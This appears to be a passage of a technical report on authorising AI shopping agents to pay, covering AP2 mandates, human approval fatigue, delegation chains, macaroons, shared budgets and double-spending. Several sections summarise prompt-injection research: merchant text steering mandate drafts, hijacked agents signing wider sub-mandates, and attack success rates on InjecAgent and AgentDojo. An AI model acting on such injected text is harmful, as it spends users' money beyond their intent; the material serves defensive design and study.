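| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

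Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The extra benefit of arranging it around the effect is uncertain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis and call it exploratory. Half the requests their participants saw were unsafe, and sessions lasted only about 20 minutes. People who see one unsafe request among hundreds of safe ones would probably catch a smaller share.

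A trusted surface should probably show the principal's original words beside the exact fields of the draft. The surface should record those words itself, because if they come from the agent, a hijacked agent can change the instruction to match the draft.

Evidence on fatigue comes mostly from software development, where people already approve large numbers of agent actions. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by agents approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. Justified trust or a heavy workload could explain part of this, but the drop in comments fits habit better, because reviewers with good reason to trust the agents more could still inspect the code as closely as before. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with such agents. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the actions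 had been approved automatically. Some users choose automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session.

Software should be careful about what it infers from repeated approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, even though their trust has not grown. Ten confirmed orders in a row are not enough reason to suggest a higher ceiling to the café owner. Even attentive reviewers disagree about risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people who labelled 125 agent actions reached only moderate agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

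None of these studies tested people signing a payment mandate on a trusted surface. Still, their results support saving the principal's attention for a few decisions that matter, using narrow open mandates for routine orders and exact approval for rare or irreversible actions.

### Manipulation before the signature

A signature protects the text of a mandate from alteration after signing, but it does not protect the information used to draft that text. Suppose the restaurant group's agent copies the flour mill's new account number from a forged invoice into the draft. If the finance director signs without phoning the mill to check it, the signature will protect the wrong number from alteration.

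AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, the planting of text that changes what a language model does. AP2 therefore tells implementers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. It relies on constraints to limit the harm. A manipulated agent may choose a poor product, but the check on the closed mandate should keep the loss "strictly bounded".

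This argument works if the principal has signed the right constraints. An agent hijacked on Thursday cannot exceed the £300 ceiling that the café owner signed on Monday, but one manipulated before it writes Monday's draft can propose a higher ceiling or leave out the list of roasters. The owner is then protected only if she notices, and the studies of approval give little reason to count on that.

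*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this failure in a test system. A user asked for a camera costing no more than $50. Merchant-supplied material influenced the draft of an open mandate, which the user then approved with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee. The agent later signed a purchase of the same camera at $80, without anyone having forged a signature or hidden a field.

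The demonstration is part of a wider analysis of AP2 version 0.2, in which Aviv and colleagues examined five ways of deploying the protocol. In the simplest, one shopping agent deals with one merchant agent. The other four give each side its own tool server, split each side into several agents, place a marketplace between the buyer and the sellers, or connect both sides to the same tool server. The last arrangement is especially exposed to manipulation because one compromised server can influence both sides' agents.

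The analysis lists 48 threats. Ten concern manipulated meaning, as in the camera purchase, and nine concern signatures that a verifier attributes to the wrong party. Thirteen come from compromised software or false identities, nine from mismatched or reused transaction data, and seven from gaps in the records. To rank them, Aviv and colleagues used a published scoring system that combines two numbers:

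score = 0.97 × (*B* + *F*) / 2

*B* is a standard measure of a software flaw's severity, from 0 to 10. *F* is the sum of ten scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features of agents that can make the flaw worse, such as autonomy and tool use. The factor is 0.97 because the attacks had worked in demonstrations but had not been observed in live use. Manipulation of information before signing received *B* = 8.3 and *F* = 6.5, which gives 7.2, within the high range of 7.0 to 8.9.

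Eight of the 48 threats reached the high band in at least one deployment, but small changes in scoring could alter that count. For example, lowering *F* by half a point for manipulation before signing would reduce that threat's score to 6.9, which is medium. The scores assume that the operator has added no defences.

One person assigned the original scores, so Aviv and colleagues asked eight others from universities and industry to score 25 of the threats by the same method. Each scored 15, and 111 of the 120 ratings fell in the original severity band. Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.984. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was 0.802, but with a wide 95% interval from 0.520 to 0.978. The raters thus applied the method consistently, but their agreement does not show how often the attacks would occur or how much they would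 cost.

No complete public deployment of AP2 was available to test, so the team built its own, with all five arrangements. They used it to run five demonstrations, which together covered all eight high-rated threats. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work inside AP2, but not whether a card network's or bank's fraud checks would stop the payment.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum and make clear when a mandate does not restrict the payee. The surface should also reject a maximum above the user's own limit and sign only what it displayed. It must get the user's limit from a source other than the agent. The café owner could type £300 into the surface herself, which takes a few seconds and keeps the figure out of the agent's control.

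### Binding the decision to the signature

Careful drafting cannot prevent every harmful choice within a mandate's limits. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) measured how far merchant-controlled product text could influence AP2's sample shopping agents. They distinguished three outcomes: an agent could look up another person's payment details, prepare a basket that differed from the merchant's listing, or choose a more expensive product from those displayed.

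These outcomes occurred in 90%, 56% and 73.3% of trials with the small Google models that the samples use or are moving to. The first two rates come from 50 trials each and the third from 90. All three rates are closer to a worst case than an average, because the researchers had refined the wording over several rounds. No human reviewers took part, so the rates measure what agents did, not what people would have approved. Changing the model helped in some cases. Across 17 Google models, the rate for choosing the more expensive product ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose it in 1.2% of trials.

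The proposed defence, A-VIP, compares the agent's later steps with the user's signed request and with a record of what the merchant displayed, rather than trying to recognise manipulative text. For payment details, the agent receives a single-use token tied to the user's session, the basket and the merchant. This token replaces the user's name or email address, which the agent previously supplied, so the agent cannot ask for another person's card.

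To check the basket, A-VIP records each product, price and currency when the merchant displays them. It accepts the basket only if every line matches that record, no quantity exceeds the request, and the total equals the sum of the lines. It also checks that the payment goes to the merchant that displayed the product. If the roaster lists beans at £14.50 a bag and the café owner asks for 20 bags, the beans must cost £290. A-VIP would refuse the basket if it included a £12 grinder brush that the roaster never listed.

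In the tests, these checks caught all seven kinds of altered basket without rejecting a legitimate one. They use only comparisons and arithmetic, so rewording the product text does not affect them. AP2's existing constraints provide part of this protection when someone fills them in. A list of allowed payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a ceiling at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated ones. Both constraints let through 597 baskets with an unwanted extra because the total had not changed. AP2's sample agent for users who are present leaves the constraints empty.

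A more expensive product chosen from the merchant's real listing passes every check in A-VIP, because the basket matches what the merchant displayed. The checks rejected none of 68 such baskets. A-VIP therefore requires the user to confirm the purchase if the request has no spending limit and the chosen product costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 baskets. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product that came without a budget, but none of the eight that stated a budget.

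The confirmation protects only users who read it, as Louck and colleagues acknowledge. The rule also gives no warning when the promoted product is the cheapest. A clear budget in the signed request avoids unnecessary prompts, but it also lets the agent pick the more expensive product if it is within that budget.

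## Passing part of the authority to another agent

The café owner's mandate lets her ordering agent pass authority to one further agent. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes why agents delegate. An orchestrator, the agent that plans a task, splits the work and assigns each part to a specialised sub-agent, which may delegate again. The café's ordering agent might delegate the espresso blend order to an agent that knows one roaster's catalogue.

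An agent can delegate more safely by giving the second agent its own key and a narrower mandate, called a sub-mandate, that a verifier can trace back to the owner. Sharing a copy of the original mandate and the first agent's private key is the quickest method, but the second agent would then hold the full £300 limit for both roasters, and an auditor could not tell the two agents apart. Every extra agent is also one more target for prompt injection. Keeping the agents' combined spending within the owner's limit requires a separate mechanism.

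### The attenuation rule

Racioppi accepts a sub-mandate M′ issued under a mandate M only if

Σ′ ⊆ Σ, Γ′ ⊇ Γ, V′ ⊆ V, and κ′ is no weaker than κ.

The sub-mandate's permitted actions must be a subset of the parent's, and its validity period must fall inside the parent's. Its conditions Γ must include all of the parent's and may add more, because a longer list of conditions leaves fewer circumstances in which the agent may act. The oversight class κ may change from "auto" to "confirm" but not back, because otherwise an agent that needed approval could avoid it by delegating the job.

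For this rule, Σ must be the set of permitted calls, not the list of grants. A grant with a £150 ceiling does not appear in a parent mandate whose only grant has a £300 ceiling, but the parent permits every order that the £150 grant permits.

Kroehl defines how to compare each kind of limit in a sub-mandate with the parent's. A list must be a subset of the parent's list, a range must lie inside the parent's range, and an exact value must stay the same. Rate limits are comparable only over the same period. A limit of 24 orders a day averages one an hour, but it permits all 24 in a single hour, so it is not narrower than a limit of 10 an hour. If the verifier cannot determine which limit is narrower, it must reject the sub-mandate.

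A sub-mandate can also widen authority by leaving something out. If it omits the parent's ceiling, it has no ceiling, so Kroehl's verifier rejects it. Dropping a prohibition also widens authority, even though the sub-mandate then contains fewer grants.

### Why the verifier checks every link

The agent that passed the authority on, not the owner, signs the last mandate in a chain. If the roaster's system checked only that signature, an attacker who had hijacked the ordering agent could sign a £3,000 sub-mandate for a helper, and the system would accept it.

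The verifier has to compare each mandate with the one directly above it, because comparing only the last mandate with the owner's can miss a violation. Suppose the owner allows £300 an order, the ordering agent passes a £150 limit to agent B, and B passes a £250 limit to agent C. C's limit is below the owner's, but it is £100 more than B was allowed to pass on. If every mandate is within the one above it, the last is also within the owner's.

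In Kroehl's procedure, the agent sends all the earlier mandates with its request. The verifier checks the signature and format of each one, then follows the pointer from each sub-mandate to its parent and confirms that the sub-mandate was signed by the holder named in the parent. The sub-mandate may include a hash of its parent, which fixes the exact version. The verifier rejects a chain with a missing parent or a repeated identifier, applies the earliest expiry date in the chain, and follows at most eight levels of delegation. The draft's 26 published test cases do not cover delegation, so two programs could pass them all and still produce different results for the same sub-mandate.

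### Macaroons step by step

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) builds attenuation into the token itself using HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short tag. Nobody can compute the right tag without the key, and the tag does not reveal the key.

Suppose the roaster's server issues a macaroon to the café's ordering agent. The server holds a secret root key *k*, chooses a random identifier and computes

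*t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

It then adds the owner's ceiling as a caveat, a restriction that a program can test:

*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "amount ≤ £300")

The ordering agent receives the identifier, the caveat and *t*₁. To delegate, it adds a caveat of its own, using *t*₁ as the key:

*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "amount ≤ £150")

It gives the sub-agent the identifier, both caveats and *t*₂, but keeps *t*₁ to itself. When the sub-agent places an order, the server uses the identifier to find *k*, recomputes all three tags and compares the last one with *t*₂. It then tests every caveat against the order.

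The sub-agent can narrow the token again without contacting the server, because *t*₂ can serve as the next key. It cannot remove the £150 caveat, because a macaroon without that caveat has to end in *t*₁, and the sub-agent cannot compute *t*₁ from *t*₂. Adding "amount ≤ £3,000" does not raise the limit, since all the caveats must hold. The server therefore never has to compare a sub-mandate with its parent. But the ordering agent must keep *t*₁ secret, because anyone who obtains it has the broader token.

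A caveat can also require proof from another service, such as an app where the owner approves orders. The agent that adds the caveat creates a new key and encrypts one copy for the app and another for the roaster's server. Once the owner approves, the app uses that key to make a second macaroon, which the sub-agent presents alongside the first. The second macaroon may last only seconds. A designer could use such a caveat to carry the "confirm" class down a chain.

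The main weakness of macaroons is that checking one requires the root key, and anyone with the root key can create macaroons with any limits they like. The café's bank or an auditor would have to take the roaster's word that the token was valid. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it. Birgisson and colleagues concede that basic macaroons' only real advantages over earlier public-key systems are efficiency and ease of adoption. They also outline a public-key variant that removes the verification problem.

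### Public-key chains step by step

In a public-key chain, each holder signs a statement that names the next holder's key. With the owner as P, the ordering agent as A and the sub-agent as B, the chain for one order looks like this:

*c*₁ = P signs "two roasters, £300 an order, holder: A's public key"

*c*₂ = A signs "one roaster, £150 an order, holder: B's public key, parent: H(*c*₁)"

*c*₃ = B signs "this order for £140, parent: H(*c*₂)"

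The verifier needs P's public key from a source it trusts. It uses that key to check *c*₁, which contains A's public key. It then uses A's key to check *c*₂, which contains B's public key, and uses B's key to check the order. Kroehl's format names each agent by an identifier instead of a key, so the verifier also has to find the key for each identifier.

A could write £3,000 in *c*₂, and the signature would still be valid. A verifier would detect the excess only by comparing *c*₂ with *c*₁. A public-key chain therefore relies on every verifier to implement the attenuation rule correctly.

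| | Macaroon | Public-key chain |
|---|---|---|
| Who can verify it | The service that issued it, or anyone to whom that service gives the root key | Anyone who has the chain and the principal's public key |
| Who must share a secret | Each holder shares its current tag with the issuing service | Nobody |
| What a holder needs in order to delegate | The current tag | Its own private key and the next holder's public key |
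| What stops a holder from widening the limits | Earlier caveats stay in force | The verifier compares each link with its parent |
| What a thief can do with a copy | Use it within its caveats | Nothing without the last holder's private key |
| Evidence of who delegated | None in the basic design | A signature from each holder |

Macaroons suit a roaster that issues and checks its own tokens. A public-key chain is better if a merchant, a payment provider and later an auditor all have to check the same purchase, because sharing a macaroon's root key would let each of them forge permissions.

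### When valid sub-mandates add up to too much

Attenuation limits each sub-mandate to the authority of its parent, but it doesn't limit the total across sub-mandates. Suppose a restaurant group lets its purchasing agent spend £1,000 in total. The agent signs one sub-mandate of £600 for vegetables and another of £600 for cleaning supplies. Each satisfies the rule because £600 is less than £1,000, but together they allow £1,200. Ten sub-mandates of £1,000 each would also satisfy the rule and would allow £10,000.

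In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) point out that narrowing a permission does not use it up. Two agents can both hold permission to buy from the same mill without widening anyone's authority, but they cannot both spend the last £50.

Current formats leave this problem to other software. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity and delegation, treats the budget in each token as a limit on that token alone. The verifier does not add up spending, so the system running the agents has to enforce the total. Racioppi lists how to handle quotas under delegation as one of Mandato's six open design points.

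One remedy is to split the budget, so that

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

where each *b* is one sub-agent's share and *B* is the amount the parent has left. Shares of £600 and £400 satisfy this, and whatever the purchasing agent passes on it can no longer spend itself. The split also needs a record that the purchasing agent cannot alter. A verifier that receives the vegetable agent's chain does not see the cleaning agent's, so a hijacked purchasing agent could sign £600 twice.

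*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 budget overruns by language-model agents, enforces the splitting of a budget inside a single program. Its budget object, written in the programming language Rust, has no copy function, and splitting it uses up the original. A program that tries to spend from the original after the split will not compile. This does not protect against code that can create a new budget from nothing, or cover agents that run outside that program.

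The other remedy is to keep one shared counter of what remains of the £1,000 and approve a payment only if it fits within that amount. The counter has to handle simultaneous requests safely, which is a redemption problem. The table compares the options if the vegetable agent turns out to need £600 and the cleaning agent £200.

| Arrangement | Most the agents can spend | Outcome for these needs | If the link to the central record fails |
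|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate ceilings of £600 | £1,200 | Both needs met | Both agents can continue |
| Fixed shares of £500 | £1,000 | The vegetable agent stops £100 short, and the cleaning agent leaves £300 unspent | Both can continue within their shares |
| One shared counter | £1,000 | Both needs met | All spending stops |
| Shares of £500 with transfers | £1,000 | Both needs met after a £100 transfer | Both can continue within their shares, but transfers stop |

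Fixed shares leave more money unused as the number of agents grows. If the purchasing agent might need ten helpers and gives each £100 in advance, none of them can place a £150 order, even when the other nine have spent nothing.

Keeping several copies of the counter to cope with outages can lead to overspending. If two copies lose contact when £50 remains, each can approve a £50 payment. After they reconnect, both may show a balance of zero, which looks correct although £100 has been paid. Zhu and Wang show that any design that lets both sides of a broken connection spend from the same unassigned sum risks an overspend. Their system gives each branch an exclusive share and transfers unused credit when the connection allows.

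Refunding an allowance can also cause overspending. In Zhu and Wang's example, a mandate permits two paid actions, one each for workers A and B. B uses its action. A sends a payment but never receives the reply, so the controlling software treats the payment as failed and refunds A's allowance. B spends that allowance, and then A's original payment goes through. The workers have made three payments under a mandate that permits two. Waiting longer before the refund would not make it safe, because the software cannot distinguish a failed payment from a slow one.

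Zhu and Wang's system holds the allowance until it receives either a signed receipt or proof that the payment did not happen and cannot happen later. If neither arrives, the money stays locked. Their guarantee holds only if every payment passes through a gateway that caps the charge and refuses duplicates. They tested the design with small formal models and by deliberately crashing the software, but not in live use.

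If one payment provider handles all the payments, a shared counter is probably better, because the provider has to be online to pay anyway. Shares make more sense when agents spend through several providers with no common record.

### *Bounded Agents*: limits computed outside the agent

In a public-key chain, one agent writes the limits for the next. Muruaga, in a paper from August 2026, has infrastructure outside the language model write them instead. A gateway between the agents and their tools holds a signed record of the session and checks every action.

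The principal chain is the sequence ⟨*p*₀, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ⟩, where *p*₀ is the human who starts the task, *p*₁ is the orchestrator and the rest are sub-agents. The infrastructure computes the scope *S* of each new agent as

*S*(*p*ᵢ) = *S*(*p*ᵢ₋₁) ⊓ *S*_role(*p*ᵢ)

*S*(*p*ᵢ₋₁) is the delegating agent's scope, and *S*_role(*p*ᵢ) is the scope attached to the new agent's role. The operation ⊓ keeps only the resources, action types and data classes that both scopes permit. It also merges their lists of forbidden combinations, so prohibitions accumulate down the chain. A hijacked orchestrator can still delegate a task, but it cannot write the sub-agent's scope.

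The session also has six ceilings, which can only stay level or fall along the chain:

- delegation depth, the number of times agents may pass authority on;
- cumulative blast radius, which adds up scores from 0 to 1 for the harm each resource could cause;
- irreversible effects;
- the sensitivity class of the data;
- combinations of actions across different domains;
- computing cost.

None of these is the total amount paid out. Muruaga also leaves checks on individual values, such as an amount or a payee, to other systems. The café owner would still need her £300 ceiling.

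Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can never reach more resources than the agent that delegated to it. The proof relies on scopes that only shrink, ceilings that never rise, and a rule that counts the parent's past use of the blast-radius budget against the sub-agent. But the proof covers only a single chain of delegation. By default, each agent's blast-radius ceiling is 70% of the one above. An orchestrator with a ceiling of 1.0 could therefore create two sub-agents with ceilings of 0.7 each, for a total of 1.4, without contradicting the theorem. This is the same problem as with the two £600 sub-mandates. To prevent it, the gateway would have to keep one count for all the sub-agents.

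The gateway keeps one history of action types for the whole session. If the policy forbids reading confidential files and then sending external email, two sub-agents cannot get around the ban by doing one step each. An attacker can still get around it by splitting the steps across two sessions.

Only 99 of the 3,154 test instances in Muruaga's evaluation are delegation chains. These chains have two to eight hops, and the software gave the expected answer for all of them, permitting 23 and refusing 76. These results show that the software follows the model, but not how well the model would work in a real company. Most of the other tests measure whether the gateway blocks a harmful action that an agent has already tried to take.

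| Benchmark and attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench (400 cases) | 100% | 15.0% |
| AgentDojo, sending out data or money | 75% to 100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation of records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

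The gateway works best against attacks that need a forbidden combination of steps. It is much weaker when a single permitted action does the damage, as in the direct-harm cases. The results also depend on a complete policy. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair, the success rate of data-theft attacks on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%.

The gateway also blocked some legitimate work. Across 949 AgentDojo runs, the share of user tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points under the strict setting, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human approved the actions that needed approval. The authorisation check took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of calls on an idle laptop, excluding network delays. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and nobody has checked the proofs by machine.

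### Delegation in AP2

AP2 version 0.2 does not define how one shopping agent passes a mandate to another. Its documentation describes such delegation as conceptually possible but outside the current specification.

For now, a principal who wants two agents to shop has two practical options. She can sign a separate open mandate for each agent, but then she has to divide the budget between the mandates herself. Or she can have one agent sign every purchase the other prepares, which keeps the budget in one place but means the signing agent relies on the basket the other agent prepared.

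## Redeeming a mandate

When an agent redeems a mandate, the verifier has to check the closed mandate and use up the permission. The check requires the documents the agent presents, a few keys the verifier already trusts and a clock. Using up the permission is harder because a signature stays valid however often somebody presents it, so the verifier has to keep its own record of what the agent has spent.

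### The five roles in a purchase

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the product, assembles the basket and makes the purchase.
- The trusted surface shows the user the mandates and obtains her consent.
- The merchant prices and signs the basket, which then becomes the "checkout", and fulfils the order.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the user's payment methods and releases a payment credential for one purchase.
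- The merchant payment processor handles the payment for the merchant.

One company can play several roles, and then has the duties of each. AP2's specification lists five roles. The card network is not one of them, but it may check the payment mandate alongside the credential provider. The overview in AP2's documentation adds card networks and card issuers as a sixth role.

### A $199 purchase under a $200 mandate

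AP2 publishes sample mandates for buying a pair of shoes. The open payment mandate is dated 02:12:37 UTC on 28 April 2026 and expires one hour later. It allows a payment of up to 20,000 cents to one merchant, contains the agent's public key, and refers to an open checkout mandate for the shoes. The label on the signing key shows that an agent provider signed it.

The agent closes the payment mandate 13 seconds later. The whole purchase runs as follows:

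1. The agent asks the merchant for a checkout. The merchant returns the items and the price with its signature over them.
2. The agent computes a hash of the signed checkout and writes it into a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. The payment mandate also names the merchant, the card and the amount, 19,900 cents.
3. The agent signs both closed mandates with its own key.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and returns a payment credential.
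5. The agent sends that credential to the merchant, together with the open and closed checkout mandates. The merchant checks the mandates and asks its processor to take the payment.
6. The processor confirms that the credential belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor then issue signed receipts.

With a payment method that pushes money to the merchant, such as a bank transfer, the merchant waits for confirmation that the funds have arrived instead of requesting them.

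### One hash in two mandates

The merchant needs to know which goods the user authorised, and the credential provider needs to know how much it may release and to whom. AP2 therefore gives each party a separate mandate, and links the two through one hash:

*h* = H(signed checkout)

The closed checkout mandate stores *h* in its "checkout_hash" field, and the closed payment mandate stores it in "transaction_id". If the merchant changes the price or the shoe size and signs a new checkout, the hash changes and neither mandate matches it. For the same reason, a thief who copies the payment mandate cannot use it to pay for a different basket.

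Each closed mandate also contains a hash of the open mandate presented with it. Without this second hash, an attacker could pair a closed mandate with a different open mandate that has looser limits and names the same agent key.

The hash also hides the basket from the credential provider, as long as nobody can guess the hashed text. If the signature method always produces the same signature for the same text, a provider could collect signed checkouts for a shop's popular products, hash each one and look for a match. AP2's specification prevents this by requiring a method that adds fresh randomness to every signature, such as ECDSA. Its security page instead allows any method if the checkout contains enough random data.

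UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* points out this inconsistency. UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol) is a common format for purchases between agents and merchants, and the extension specifies how to use AP2 within it. Every UCP checkout has a unique ID, which should make the hash unpredictable under either rule. Merchants can satisfy both versions for now by using ECDSA.

### What each verifier checks

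The credential provider checks the payment mandate in three steps, which AP2 prescribes for any mandate chain:

1. It verifies the signature on the open mandate with a key it trusts. It then verifies the signature on the closed mandate with the agent key named in the open one.
2. It confirms that the closed mandate repeats, unchanged, any value that the open mandate already fixed.
3. It tests the closed mandate against every constraint.

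In the sample, 19,900 cents is below the maximum, both mandates use dollars, and the payee is the only permitted merchant. If the user had approved the exact purchase herself, there would be no open mandate and no constraints to test.

The sample's other constraint, the reference constraint, is harder to check. It requires the order to derive from a particular open checkout mandate, but the agent sends the checkout mandate to the merchant, so a credential provider that holds only the payment mandate can't tell whether the constraint is satisfied. AP2 lets the parties share mandates under separate agreements but does not define how. Since a verifier must refuse when it cannot confirm a constraint, a strict credential provider might have to reject AP2's sample.

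The merchant applies the same three steps to the checkout mandate and also compares the checkout hash with the hash of the latest checkout it signed. UCP specifies a more detailed sequence. The merchant first rejects any request that lacks a mandate. It then verifies the mandate's signature, key and expiry, extracts the checkout from it, and verifies its own signature on that checkout. Finally, it compares the checkout's ID, items and totals with the current session. Once both sides have agreed to use AP2, neither may fall back to an ordinary checkout, so an attacker can't avoid the checks by leaving out the mandate.

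The payment processor has to confirm that the payment credential matches the checkout. AP2 suggests placing the closed payment mandate inside the credential. The processor can then compare the transaction ID in that mandate with the checkout hash it receives from the merchant to confirm that the payment and checkout mandates concern the same purchase.

### Changing one field at a time

The table shows which check fails if the agent, or an attacker who controls it, changes one detail of the sample purchase and signs the result.

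| Field | Change | Check that fails | Who detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $249 instead of $199 | Amount range, because 24,900 exceeds 20,000 | Credential provider |
| Merchant | A second shop as payee | Allowed payees | Credential provider |
| Checkout | A new basket with the old checkout mandate | Checkout hash | Merchant |
| Agent key | Another agent signs the closed mandates | Signature, because the key differs from the one in the open mandate | Credential provider and merchant |
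| Time | Presentation at 03:13 UTC | Expiry, because the open mandate ended at 03:12:37 | Credential provider |

If an outsider alters a closed mandate after the agent has signed it, the agent's signature fails whichever field the outsider changed.

The sample's closed payment mandate has no expiry date, so its only deadline comes from the open mandate. A UCP checkout lasts six hours by default, so the merchant's offer could still be open after the agent's permission to accept it has expired.

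A smaller change to the price is harder to catch. If the agent signs a payment of $199.90 for the $199 checkout, the amount is still within the range. None of AP2's listed checks explicitly compares the payment amount with the checkout total. The processor's duty to match the credential to the checkout may cover this, but the processor should still compare the two figures directly.

When a check fails, the verifier returns a receipt with an error code. AP2 uses "invalid credential" for a mandate that fails verification and "invalid mandate" for one that does not authorize the requested action. Both errors are final, so the agent should not present the same mandate again. UCP has separate codes for an expired mandate and for a mandate tied to another checkout, so the cause is easier to find.

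### Presenting the same permission twice

If the agent presents the sample mandates again ten minutes later, all the signatures and hashes still verify, the amount is still in range, and the one-hour limit has not passed. The second payment goes through too, unless someone has recorded the first.

The same closed mandate may arrive twice because a program retries after a slow response or a thief submits a copy taken from a log. The sample's closed payment mandate contains a nonce, a random value for one-time use. A verifier that stores the nonces it has accepted can detect the repeat and refuse it.

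An agent can also close the same open mandate twice. Suppose it requests a checkout for a second pair of shoes and signs a new payment mandate for $199 with a new nonce. The $200 ceiling applies to each payment separately, so both payments pass and the user spends $398. Stored nonces do not prevent this, because the second nonce is new. The verifier needs a record of the open mandate. It should identify the mandate by the part the issuer signed, because a hash of the whole presentation changes if the agent reveals different fields.

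The parties must also decide who keeps this record. The sample permits only one merchant, so that merchant could notice the second order. If the mandate allowed three shops, each would see only its own sales. A credential provider sees every payment made with its payment methods, but the sample does not restrict the payment method, so an agent connected to two wallets could close the mandate once with each. The drafter can prevent this by allowing a single payment method held by one credential provider.

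### Two requests for the last £100

A record of earlier spending can still fail when two requests arrive at once. Suppose the restaurant group's helpers share one counter, £100 remains, and the vegetable agent and the cleaning agent each ask to spend £70. If the verifier first reads the balance and later writes the new one, the steps can interleave like this:

| Step | Vegetable agent's request | Cleaning agent's request | Recorded balance |
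|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the balance: £100 | | £100 |
| 2 | | Read the balance: £100 | £100 |
| 3 | £70 is less than £100, so approve | | £100 |
| 4 | | £70 is less than £100, so approve | £100 |
| 5 | Write £100 − £70 | | £30 |
| 6 | | Write £100 − £70 | £30 |

The group has now spent £140 of its last £100. The counter still shows £30, so a third request for £30 would pass too.

The remedy is to check and deduct in one atomic step, which means that no other request can read or change the balance in between. With *r* for the remaining balance and *a* for the requested amount, the step is:

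if *r* ≥ *a*, set *r* to *r* − *a* and approve; otherwise refuse

A database can do this with a single conditional command. Whichever request arrives first leaves £30, and the other fails.

AP2's budget constraint requires the verifier to add the amount to the running total after approval. It does not require an atomic step, so the sequence in the table can occur.

The check on the number of payments passes when the maximum is greater than or equal to the "current occurrences", but AP2 doesn't define whether these include the payment under review. The café owner set a maximum of four orders. A verifier that counts only completed orders would accept a fifth, because the count is still four when it checks. The verifier should count the new order before making the comparison.

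### Verify, reserve, execute, then commit or release

A verifier that deducts money before a payment has to put it back if the payment fails. It can do this by recording reserved money separately from spent money. Let *B* be the budget, *C* the total of confirmed payments and *R* the total of reservations. The agent can then spend at most *B* − *C* − *R*. A redemption goes through these steps:

1. **Verify.** Check the signatures, hashes, dates and constraints. This comes first so that invalid requests do not tie up the budget.
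2. **Reserve.** In one atomic step, confirm that *a* ≤ *B* − *C* − *R* and add *a* to *R*. Store the reservation under a unique payment ID.
3. **Execute.** Send the payment with that ID.
4. **Commit or release.** If the payment provider confirms success, move *a* from *R* to *C*. If it confirms that the payment failed and cannot complete later, subtract *a* from *R*.
5. **If the outcome is unknown,** keep the reservation and ask the provider what happened to the payment with that ID.

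The payment ID serves as an idempotency key. A provider that supports such keys treats every request with the same ID as one payment and returns the original result, so a retry can take the money twice only if it uses a new ID.

If the vegetable agent's £70 payment times out, releasing its reservation would risk the same kind of overspend as the early refund in Zhu and Wang's example. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) state in *Provable Authority* that software must treat a timeout after a possible submission as an unknown state and query the payment system before it submits anything new.

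Keeping the reservation limits the cleaning agent to spending £30 until the provider answers, even if the £70 payment never went through. That seems better than an overspend in most cases, but if the provider doesn't answer for hours, a person will have to investigate.

### The untrusted agent and the single-use rule

AP2 makes the shopping agent mainly responsible for ensuring single use. The agent must not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection receipt for the previous one. But AP2's threat model counts that agent as a potential attacker. The agent can ignore the rule if it is hijacked, or break it by accident if it is faulty.

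AP2's security page makes the problem worse by telling the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, meaning the language model, to avoid signing overlapping closed mandates. This may be a drafting slip. AP2's implementation guidance makes more sense because it suggests giving this job to deterministic code. The security page also requires that receipts be protected from the language model, so that a manipulated model cannot fake a merchant's rejection of the first order. These safeguards help against prompt injection but not against an attacker who controls the agent's whole program, and a verifier cannot see whether an agent has them.

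Verifiers also have some duties, which depend on what the mandate contains. A verifier must evaluate every constraint, so it has to track earlier payments if the mandate includes a recurrence limit or a budget. If the mandate has neither, AP2 says only that credential providers, networks and processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates or cancel payment credentials they have already issued. A credential provider that accepted the sample $200 mandate twice would therefore not break any explicit rule.

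As a result, verifiers have stricter duties for mandates meant for repeated purchases than for single-purchase mandates. A drafter can make the stricter duties apply to the shoe mandate by adding a recurrence limit of one and a total budget of $200. The verifier then has to track the remaining budget, which is $1 after a $199 payment. It would be better for AP2 to require credential providers to perform the check that is now optional, since they have to be online anyway to release a payment credential.

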